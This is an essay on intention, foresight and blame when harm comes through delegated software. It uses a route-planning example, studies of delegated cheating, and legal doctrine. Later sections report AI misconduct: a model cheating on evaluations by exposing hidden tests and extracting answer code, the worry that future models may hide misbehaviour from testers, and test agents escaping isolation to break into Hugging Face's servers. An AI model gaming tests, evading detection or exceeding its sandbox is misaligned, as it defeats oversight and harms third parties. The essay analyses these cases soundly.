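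The researchers had also removed the line in which the board says "We don't care at all". The gap between the average ratings for harm and help fell from 6.2 to 3.1 on their scale from 0 to 8. Since they changed two things at once, we can't tell which change halved the gap, but a smaller gap would fit the third explanation if the callous remark had caused part of the original gap.

The board in Michael and Szigeti's study had heard about the harm before it decided. A firm that sends plans straight to its drivers' phones may never have a point when anyone, individually or together, considers the danger. These findings therefore don't show that people would say the delivery firm endangered the children intentionally if nobody there had thought of it.

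### When the person only sets the goal

There seems to be no published experiment in which participants judge whether a person intentionally brought about a side effect that an AI system caused while pursuing the person's goal. The closest is Carro and Lagnado's work on the user whose AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. The hacking is a means, like the skipped breaks, rather than a side effect, and participants rated blame, causation and foreseeability instead of intentional action. The table gives the average ratings for the user in several versions of the story, on a scale from 0 to 100.

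| Version of the story | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 87 | 81 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the hacking | 50 | 42 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 41 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the hacking, and the story describes the AI as two separate parts | 28 | 18 |

Participants blamed the user about as much when the user chose a harmless goal as when the AI chose it. They may have blamed the user only for using the system, not for choosing the goal. Or they may have been unsure how to answer and picked a number near the middle of the scale.

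In the last version, a language model plans the hacking and a separate tool carries it out. The user's blame fell by almost half, even though the user did nothing different and participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. The user was also blamed less when Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. A delivery manager might therefore seem less to blame if the firm described its software as a planner, a map service and a dispatcher, though the drivers' day would be the same.

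Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI system told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. The person's average blame was 94 and the AI's was 26. In both arrangements, whoever chose the illegal means got more blame. But a human who set the harmless goal got 50, about twice as much as an AI that did the same.

Knobe's design would be easy to adapt to the delivery firm. Participants would read that a manager asked a program for the fastest routes, and that the chosen route made a street outside a school either more dangerous or safer. In half the stories the manager would know this beforehand, and in the other half would never have thought about it. The three explanations make fairly similar predictions about the manager who knows. Participants' answers about the manager who never thought about it would help distinguish the explanations, especially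 if some participants read that the map clearly marked the school.

### Intention or blame

The chairman in Knobe's story says that he just wants profit. Most readers still say that he harmed the environment intentionally, though they can hardly have concluded that he was aiming at the harm.

How we should interpret people's answers depends on which explanation is right. If Knobe is right, "intentionally" is partly a moral word, and people can truthfully apply it to a manager who foresees the danger at the school without implying that the manager wanted or needed it. If blame distorts the answers, they are mainly evidence of how much people blame the manager. If people are responding to an attitude, their answers do concern the manager's mind, but they have noticed indifference to the children, which a manager can have without aiming to endanger them.

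Judgements of blame and intention tend to go together, but people can blame someone for a harm without calling it intentional. In the German study, the 110 people who said that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame on the scale from 1 to 6. Those who said that he had gave him an average of 5.3. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* summarises a theory by Malle and his colleagues that fits this result. In their theory, blame for an unintentional harm depends on whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. Parents who think that the manager should have looked at the map can therefore blame the manager without claiming that the manager endangered their children on purpose.

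Philosophers disagree about how much these findings should matter to them. *How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts* argues that finding out how people's concept of intentionality works does not settle philosophical arguments about it. Knobe also allows that side effects might be unintentional even if people ordinarily call them intentional. How much the findings matter depends largely on what a philosopher is claiming. A survey cannot show whether the chairman planned around the harm, which is Bratman's test. But anyone who claims to describe what we ordinarily mean by "intentionally" has to explain why nine Germans in ten apply the word to a side effect that the chairman did not need.

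## Suspected outcomes and deliberate ignorance

Most of the managers discussed so far either expected an outcome or never considered it. Managers probably more often have an uneasy feeling that the program is squeezing the drivers but don't check, though they easily could. Recent experiments suggest that people profit from wrongdoing more readily when they can leave the details to a machine. The results show less clearly what those people thought they were asking for.

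### The die-roll experiments

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants see a die roll and report it, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. In this study the die appeared on a screen, and everyone saw the same ten rolls. Reporting them honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting a 6 every time earned 60.

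In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a program in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for the number to report for each possible roll. Some chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. In one set the reports always matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes higher, and in the third they were always 6. Others set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let those in the three delegation groups report the rolls themselves if they preferred, and about half did.

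| | Share who were honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Wrote rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set the dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

For the second study, the last three rows cover only the people who chose to delegate.

The very low figure for the dial depends partly on how the researchers counted. They treated only the "maximize accuracy" position as honest, so someone who moved the dial a single notch was a partial cheat, while someone writing rules had to enter a false number to be classed as a cheat. The researchers also compared the totals each group reported, and their main findings held.

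They had predicted that vague instructions would lead to more cheating, because people could benefit from a lie without stating it. They had not predicted the fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules. Someone who tells a program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 3 has given an explicit instruction, so deniability can hardly explain that part of the result.

### What turning the dial to profit means

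Did the people who turned the dial to profit intend a lie, foresee one, or avoid the question?

The delivery manager can get faster deliveries without changing the drivers' breaks, as Plan 2 does. In the die-roll task, however, the program can increase the payment only by reporting numbers that did not come up. Anyone who understands this and turns the dial to profit meets Davidson's test for intending the false reports, because they want the money and believe that false reports will bring it.

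Foreseeing a lie without intending it is therefore the least plausible of the three descriptions, since it would be odd to expect the false reports without also realising that the extra money comes from them.

Participants had some reason to understand this. The dial had profit at one end and accuracy at the other, and the researchers explained each interface with text and an animation. They also asked a separate group what the program would do after learning from each of the three sets of examples, and the most common answers were correct.

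But a person can have the information and not draw the conclusion from it. One participant may have turned the dial thinking "make it say six". Another may have suspected that the program would falsify the numbers and preferred not to think about it. A third may have seen the word "profit", wanted the money, and thought no further. All three would have left the dial in the same position. The researchers later asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment, among other things, but found no clear interpretation of the answers.

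A better way to identify the second participant would be to offer a free look at what the program was going to report. Somebody who is content to lie, or who has not thought about lying, has little reason to refuse. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang ran a similar experiment without AI in 2007. Participants chose between six dollars and five dollars for themselves. Their choice also determined whether another person got one dollar or five, and they could click a button for free to see which option gave the other person more. Just under half did not click. Some of them may have been incurious rather than evasive, but when participants were shown both people's payments, most gave up the extra dollar so that the other person would get five.

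### Hints and refusals

In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a person and one for a language model. The writers were then asked what they had intended the agent to report for each roll. This is the closest the die-roll studies come to a direct question about intention. By their own account, the writers requested some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, about the same share as among people who wrote rules. There was no good evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from people.

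Independent readers found requests for cheating in about 40% of the instructions, more than the writers themselves reported. Most of the additional requests were to cheat a little. Either the writers understated what they wanted, which the researchers think is possible, or the readers saw hints that weren't there.

Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes an obvious hint from a participant, who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A hint succeeds only if the other party recognises what the speaker wants, so the speaker must have the outcome in mind and be trying for it. This participant therefore differs from the manager who never considered the breaks, and is close to Davidson's typist, who tries to make ten copies without being sure of success.

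The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to language models. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people complied with only 42% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing could cost them a bonus, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people complied with 26% and GPT-4 with 61%. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

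The human refusals are still relevant to the delivery firm. If the manager tells a human dispatcher to do whatever it takes, the dispatcher may ask, "Even if the drivers lose their breaks?" and the manager has to answer. If a program simply complies, the manager never has to answer that question.

Köbis and colleagues also tested several warnings against cheating. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's own instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting the die rolls. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect on the three newer models. If route-planning programs respond similarly, "keep the drivers' breaks" should work better than "treat the drivers well". But a manager who would rather not know whether drivers get their breaks is unlikely to write either instruction.

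### The manager who never opens the plan

Suppose the manager receives Plan 4 as a file at seven in the morning, with the 41-minute average in the subject line, but never opens it. The plan goes out to the drivers at eight.

Holly Smith, in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), analyses cases like this as two successive acts. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know about the danger, but would have known if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read it a *benighting act*, because it leaves him in the dark, and the treatment an *unwitting wrongful act*. The manager's benighting act is leaving the file closed, and the act that follows is letting the vans go out.

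Most people would agree that the manager can be to blame for the first act. Smith asks the harder question of whether the second adds to the blame. A manager at another firm might leave the file closed for the same reason, but happen to have a program that returned Plan 2. If blame depends only on the benighting act, the two managers are equally blameworthy, although only one firm's drivers went without rest. Those drivers may find this hard to accept, but they can still claim an apology and compensation that the other firm's drivers cannot, because what people owe after causing harm need not match how badly they behaved.

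In "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997), Michael Zimmerman argues that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant. They are to blame for being ignorant only if they are to blame for something earlier that led to it, the benighting act. If they did that in ignorance too, the same conditions apply to it, so the chain must end with something they believed to be wrong when they did it. Zimmerman concludes that ignorant wrongdoers are to blame less often than we tend to think.

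On this account, a manager who thinks "I ought to look at this" and shuts the laptop is to blame. A manager who never thinks to look is not to blame, unless that results from something like skipping a training course they knew they should attend. This seems too lenient toward managers who care so little about drivers that the question never occurs to them. Many people condemn Knobe's chairman for his indifference, and they could condemn such a manager for the same fault. Zimmerman could answer that not thinking about the breaks is different from not caring. Someone new to the job may care a great deal about the drivers and assume that the program handles their breaks.

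As Alexander Sarch uses the term in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), wilful ignorance requires both a suspicion and a deliberate failure to take reasonable steps to find out whether it is true. The usual example is a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately doesn't look inside. Lawyers often treat such a person as being as culpable as someone who knows. Sarch thinks they are equally culpable only in some cases, depending on how serious the failure to find out was.

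A manager who suspects that the breaks are gone can check in a minute by opening the file. If they leave it closed so that they can say "nobody told me", they are plausibly as much to blame as a manager who reads Plan 4 and sends it out. A manager with the same suspicion who spends the hour helping a driver after a crash is less to blame, though they know no more about the plan than the first manager.

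The duty to look covers only what looking would reveal. The plan doesn't show the school, so a manager worried about the streets would have to check a map as well. If the manager has to check every turn for every van, the program hardly saves any work. It would be more reasonable to expect the manager to read a few plans a week, and always the first one after a change to the objective.

None of this shows that the wilfully ignorant manager *intends* the skipped breaks. But this manager can no longer use the argument from ignorance, because a person must have the skipped breaks in mind to deliberately avoid finding out about them.

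The manager's aim depends on why they keep the file closed. Suppose the manager thinks, "If I see that the breaks are gone, I'll have to put them back, and the average will go up." Keeping the file closed is then a way of keeping the breaks out of the plan, which comes close to Bratman's idea of planning around an outcome. But a manager who only wants to avoid blame would be happy to learn later that the plan had included the breaks.

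People may also fail to look because nothing feels wrong. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous and undated draft, argues that research on delegation has missed this possibility. The usual explanation of delegated cheating is that the machine creates distance between people and what they do. According to the draft, the experiments have not varied how closely a program matches its user, or measured how far users feel that its actions are their own. In its example, an investor's trading program has learned from three years of her own trades. The program's choices feel like hers, so she doesn't intervene when it starts exploiting less informed traders, even though she may be able to see every trade.

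The draft considers five objections to this idea. Two concern its use of simulated games as evidence and the risk of paternalism. The other three bear more directly on the investor:

- She could simply override the program. The draft replies that people do this only when they notice something wrong.
- If the trades feel like her own, she should be more responsible for them. The draft agrees that she remains responsible, but thinks she is less likely to exercise that responsibility when it matters.
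- This may just be automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. The draft replies that automation bias should occur with any program that seems accurate, whereas this effect should be stronger with a personalised one.

The last reply could be tested, but the draft has no data of its own. If the hypothesis is right, the investor is not wilfully ignorant, because she suspects nothing. Likewise, a delivery manager might take longer to question a program trained on the manager's own old routes than one from a stranger.

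### Expecting a kind of outcome

A person can suspect that a program will do something bad without suspecting the particular bad thing it does, just as someone can want a sloop without wanting any particular sloop.

A manager might have any of these expectations before the search:

1. The program will do something surprising.
2. It will sacrifice something that the instruction doesn't mention.
3. It will take time away from the drivers.
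4. It will cut the drivers' rest breaks.

Only the fourth expectation is foresight of the skipped breaks themselves. One reasonable test of whether the others matter is whether they point to a precaution that would have prevented the harm. The first does not. The second gives the manager a good reason to read the plan before sending it out, although it doesn't point to the breaks specifically. The third is specific enough to act on, because it gives the manager a reason to check the drivers' schedules.

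Language model developers now have expectations of roughly the third kind. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the company's new flagship. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol put code that exposed hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of set-up.

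The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR was trying to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

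Research & Development World quotes OpenAI's system card as acknowledging that its model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. After a report like this, a developer can hardly claim never to have considered that its model might break the rules of a task to get a better score. That expectation is enough for the developer to take precautions, such as keeping the answers where the model cannot reach them, but not enough to predict which file the model will open next, or that a model would break into another company's servers, as happened at Hugging Face in July.

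METR gives no figure for how often the model cheated, and it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. The tests used software tasks, so a delivery manager can learn from them only that a capable model may try to reach a target by forbidden means, and can learn nothing about a simple program that compares four routes.

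METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. With such a model, a principal could look carefully, find nothing, and still have grounds for suspicion.

### How scale changes what people can foresee

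An outcome that is unlikely for each user can be almost certain for the developer. Suppose each use of a route-planning program independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance that a single use causes no accident is 0.999, so the chance of at least one accident in *n* uses is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one accident | Expected number of accidents |
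|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 250 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A manager who uses the program once every working day uses it about 250 times a year. Each morning, this manager can reasonably think that an accident is very unlikely. A developer whose customers use the program 10,000 times can be practically certain that an accident will happen somewhere.

The developer foresees that accidents will happen, but doesn't foresee any particular one, such as a van hitting a certain child outside a certain school. On Sidgwick's definition, the developer therefore intends for accidents to happen, and so does every car maker who knows that people will die on the roads. The other three accounts avoid this conclusion because the accidents don't make deliveries faster.

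Near-certainty of an accident doesn't necessarily make releasing the program harder to justify. Ten thousand uses bring ten expected accidents but also ten thousand days of faster deliveries, so the balance of harm and benefit is the same as for a single use. But investigating a suspected fault becomes more valuable as the number of uses grows. A manager who planned to use the program once would have little reason to spend a month tracking down the fault, while a developer who spent that month could prevent about ten accidents in every 10,000 uses. In Sarch's terms, a developer who suspects a fault and doesn't look for it commits a more serious failure than a user who does the same.

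The developer also needs some idea of the accident rate. If one run in a thousand causes an accident, there is a 90% chance that 100 test runs will show none. The developer would need about 3,000 runs without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. A developer that has run only a few tests may therefore foresee no more than its customers do, though it can hardly treat those tests as evidence that the program is safe.

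The calculation also depends heavily on whether accidents in different uses are independent. Suppose the only danger is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the program's map is faulty, and a faulty map causes an accident on every use. Each use still has a 0.1% risk, and the expected number of accidents in 10,000 uses is still ten, but the chance of having none is now 99.9%. The developer would then be wrong to expect an accident, although the program is as dangerous on average as before. Copies of the same program usually share some of their faults, so real cases probably fall between these extremes.

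### Whose perspective the program should take

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf an artificial agent makes its decisions. She distinguishes "low-level" agents, such as the user of a self-driving car, from "high-level" agents, such as its designers or regulators, who can control many cars at once. She writes about attitudes to risk rather than intention or foresight, but her distinction depends on the same difference in scale.

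In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003. Even so, she thinks that many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

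A designer has to decide for all the cars together. In 100,000 independent cases, staying in the lane leads to an expected 300 deaths. Changing lanes leads to an expected 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of more than 250. From this perspective, staying in the lane seems unreasonable, although the individual cases are the same as before.

Thoma thinks this creates a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what the machine does. It seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cars. It also seems unfair to hold designers responsible for the extra deaths if they programmed the cars to be as cautious as individual users would want.

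It is easier to judge each party's foresight separately than to divide the decision between them. The car must either change lanes or stay where it is, so somebody's attitude to risk has to prevail. But we can judge the manager for taking a small risk and the developer for accepting a near-certainty, even when both judgments concern the same accident. The developer can also change what the manager foresees by telling its customers that about one use in a thousand ends in an accident. None of them could then say they had never considered the possibility.

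Thoma also discusses an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin about luck. Two people may use the same kind of car in the same way, and only one of the cars may ever have to harm someone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it unfair to hold only the unlucky user responsible, and would hold all the users responsible as a group. Thoma notes that making the company responsible would also solve the problem.

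The same reasoning would protect a delivery manager who was one of the unlucky ten in 10,000, provided the manager knew no more than the other users. But if a driver complained last week about nearly hitting a child on the school street, the manager has reason to suspect that the risk on that route is much higher than one in a thousand. The developer won't know about the complaint unless the manager passes it on.

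## Responsibility and law when nobody foresaw the harm

A developer who tests the software and a manager who reads the plans can both still fail to foresee the harm. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. Courts dealt with unforeseen harm long before philosophers wrote about such machines, and they often hold people liable without finding that anybody intended the harm.

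### The responsibility gap

Matthias was writing about machines that go on learning while people use them, such as a lift-control program that learns from the traffic in a building. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict or control everything it does.
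3. So they are not responsible for everything it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

He thought that society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

Premise 2 is false of the route-planning program. The program doesn't learn, and anyone with the street times could work out by hand that it would return Plan 4. The manager failed to predict the skipped breaks only because the manager never tried. A version trained on old routes would be harder to predict, but it could still be tested.

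Even for machines that keep learning, it matters how much prediction premise 1 requires. Dogs learn too, and nobody can predict every bite, but owners know the general risk and can keep their dogs on a lead. If this knowledge and control are enough for responsibility, premise 2 can be true without creating a gap. Matthias could reply that people have thousands of years of experience with dogs and none with a new kind of machine. That is a fair point, but it implies that the gap narrows as people gain experience with the machine.

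A common reply is that responsibility traces back to the decision to deploy. A developer who knowingly releases an unpredictable machine has made a choice and can answer for it. Hilbert and Calderonio both reason in roughly this way. But the developer is to blame only if something was wrong with that decision. Suppose the developer tested the program on thousands of routes, told customers about the remaining risk and had good reason to expect fewer accidents than human dispatchers cause. If a van then hits a child in a way nobody had imagined, the decision to deploy was still right. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a surgeon does everything properly and the patient dies.

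In her doctoral thesis on moral responsibility for unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, the philosopher Zoe Porter defends the ordinary view that humans can be responsible for these harms. She accepts that the harms lend support to arguments for a responsibility gap, because people seem to lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. "Unravelling Responsibility for AI" (2023), by Porter and several colleagues, separates four things people may mean by "responsible": having a role or task, causing an outcome, being legally liable for it and being morally responsible for it.

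This considerably weakens Matthias's conclusion. The delivery manager may have the job of keeping the routes safe, may have helped to cause the accident and may work for a firm that owes the family compensation, all without deserving blame. Premise 1 is plausible for blame, but people can cause accidents they could not have predicted and can owe compensation for them, so the gap, where it exists, is mostly a gap in blame.

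### Degrees of fault

Criminal law also has names for states of mind that fall short of intention. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and on which many US states have drawn, defines four grades of fault. For a result such as a death, they are roughly:

- **Purpose:** it is the person's conscious object to cause the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
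- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk but isn't.

For recklessness and negligence, the person must also fall grossly short of how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

Suppose a van following Plan 4 hits and kills a child outside the school. Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is a lesser offence. The table gives the highest grade of offence that each manager's state of mind would normally support, assuming the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

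| | Drivers skip their breaks | A child dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | Purpose or knowledge | Recklessness |
| **Suspected** | Recklessness | Recklessness |
| **Unforeseen** | Negligence | Negligence |

The manager who foresees the danger is at most reckless about the death, because being certain of a danger is different from being certain that somebody will die. The distinction between means and side effects also matters less in law than in the doctrine of double effect, because a killing is murder whether the death was a means (purpose) or a practically certain side effect (knowledge).

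The Code also normally limits recklessness to results within the risk that the person was aware of, but extends it to a different victim and to harm of the same kind that is not too remote or accidental. If the manager worried about pedestrians near the shops and the van killed a child near the school, the manager could still have caused the death recklessly. Worrying only about scraped paintwork probably would not be enough, and a vague expectation that optimisers do surprising things would be an even weaker basis for finding recklessness.

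In English law, which has no single criminal code, murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim he wanted to kill or seriously hurt the child. The trial judge told the jury they could infer intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords, then the highest court, thought this wording blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

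According to *Woollin*, a jury may find intention in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated this. This is a narrow version of Bentham's oblique intention. Lawyers still disagree about whether foresight of a virtual certainty *is* intention or only evidence of it. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated such foresight as evidence, but saw little practical difference between the two views.

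No delivery manager in the six cases comes close to meeting this test for a death. A developer whose program runs 10,000 times might seem to meet it, because the developer can be practically certain that an accident will happen somewhere. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that, in civil cases, a person can intend a harm merely by knowing that it is substantially certain. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, addresses a similar worry by limiting this rule to harm to a particular person or to someone in a small group in one area. Without that limit, every car maker would intend road deaths, which was the problem with Sidgwick's definition.

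### The programmer's knowledge

These grades depend on somebody's state of mind, and when programs deal with each other it may not be clear whose state of mind counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the platform off from outside market prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that offered to sell the currency ether for about ten bitcoin each, some 250 times the going rate, whenever it lacked market data. The platform automatically closed the positions of several customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought them ether at B2C2's price.

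Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. No person at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, and a program doesn't know anything, so the court looked at the knowledge of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, who was also a director of B2C2. It asked whether he had known that only a mistaken customer would accept that price and had written the program to take advantage. The majority held that he had not, because he had included the price as a precaution in case the program lost its data. The trades therefore stood.

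What Boonen knew at any time from the writing of the program until the trades was relevant. If he had learned of the fault at noon and left his program running, that knowledge would have mattered.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen a serious mistake at once. His approach makes it harder for a party to benefit from a mistake that its program could not recognize. However, it means judging B2C2 by knowledge that nobody there had at the time, much like the proposal that a manager intends whatever they would have kept.

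*Quoine* is about mistakes in contracts, so it is only a loose guide to blame for accidents. The court also relied on the fact that the programs were deterministic: they always gave the same output for the same input. A route-planning program can be deterministic too, but its programmer and the delivery manager probably work for different companies. The programmer knows that the search will drop anything that adds time, and the manager knows which streets have schools, so each may have half of the knowledge needed to foresee the harm. At B2C2, one person had both kinds of knowledge.

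### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a search that found a harmful means. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of the objective. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on several models, including an unreleased one. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards.

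The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack took about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together.

OpenAI plainly expected the agents to hack, since hacking was the task, but it says it did not expect them to hack anything outside the test. It had put them in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later description of the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed".

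Accounts differ on why the agents did it. According to KQED, OpenAI says the models reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. Hugging Face also thinks they were trying to cheat. METR, which published an independent investigation in August, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. In each account, the break-in was a means of doing well on the test, but one that OpenAI had tried to rule out. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, notes that the break-in violated OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave.

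How much OpenAI could have suspected depends largely on the dates. According to Mondaq's account, which is based on OpenAI's first disclosures, the models reached the internet on 9 July and attacked two days later. A later lawsuit, drawing on OpenAI's own technical report, gives earlier dates. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken control of an internal tool a month later. It also says that OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July.

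If the longer story is right, the break-in seems less surprising, because whoever restarted the tests had some reason to suspect that the agents might get out again, even if nobody had thought of Hugging Face. But the dates do not show who at OpenAI knew what. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring those signs would roughly amount to recklessness, and missing them to negligence.

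### The trouble with "intentionally"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, requires the access to be intentional. Weil, a law professor, says that this language was written with human intent in mind. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise describes hacking law as assuming that a human intended the break-in. The law professor Ryan Calo had already argued in "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" (2015) that legal tests of foreseeability and intent are harder to apply to machines whose useful behaviour surprises even their designers. He added that such machines could leave victims with no perpetrator whom criminal law recognises.

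The transmission argument is no better here than it was for the skipped breaks. A prosecutor could try a version of it, arguing that OpenAI intentionally ran the agents and wanted them to find whatever hacks would work, and that this is one they found. But that would make the company guilty of every break-in that a test led to, however carefully the company had tried to prevent it.

The Justice Department's own policy is another obstacle. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to a charge under the current Act.

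One provision of the Act might help prosecutors because it refers to recklessness, as Mondaq notes. That provision, section 1030(a)(5)(B), covers a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the internet and brought down many of the computers it reached. He said he had not meant to do any damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the Act as it then stood did not require him to have intended the damage as well. Morris chose the means himself and misjudged the side effects, whereas no one has shown that a person chose the means at OpenAI.

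A ruling from August 2026 also limits who can be held responsible under the Act. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, a company whose web browser includes an agent that can shop for its users. The federal appeals court for the western states held that a person, not the agent, is "accessing" Amazon's computers, but it is hard to decide which person. The user in that case had at least told the agent to go to Amazon, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face.

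Some lawyers find this result hard to accept. Johnson quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor, who told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds a person with a state of mind, which the actual case lacks.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, offers a more promising argument in the same article. He thinks only the first company could say it did not know its model could do this, and that after a second, third or fourth incident, the next one is at least "knowing". Earlier incidents do seem to show a company that a break-in is *possible*. Under the Model Penal Code, however, knowing about a result means being practically certain of it, and awareness that something may well happen again is closer to recklessness. Enough repetition can eventually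 turn awareness of a risk into practical certainty. The California Attorney General's complaint says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that continued in the same way could be nearly certain of losing control again, but still not of breaking into any particular company's servers.

### The lawsuits and the bills

Civil cases usually require less than criminal ones. On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

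California's law suits the case better than the federal one in one respect. As the complaint quotes it, the law covers a company that "accesses or causes to be accessed" another's computers, so LASST need not show that the access was OpenAI's own act. But the company must have acted "knowingly and without permission", so what OpenAI knew still matters. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

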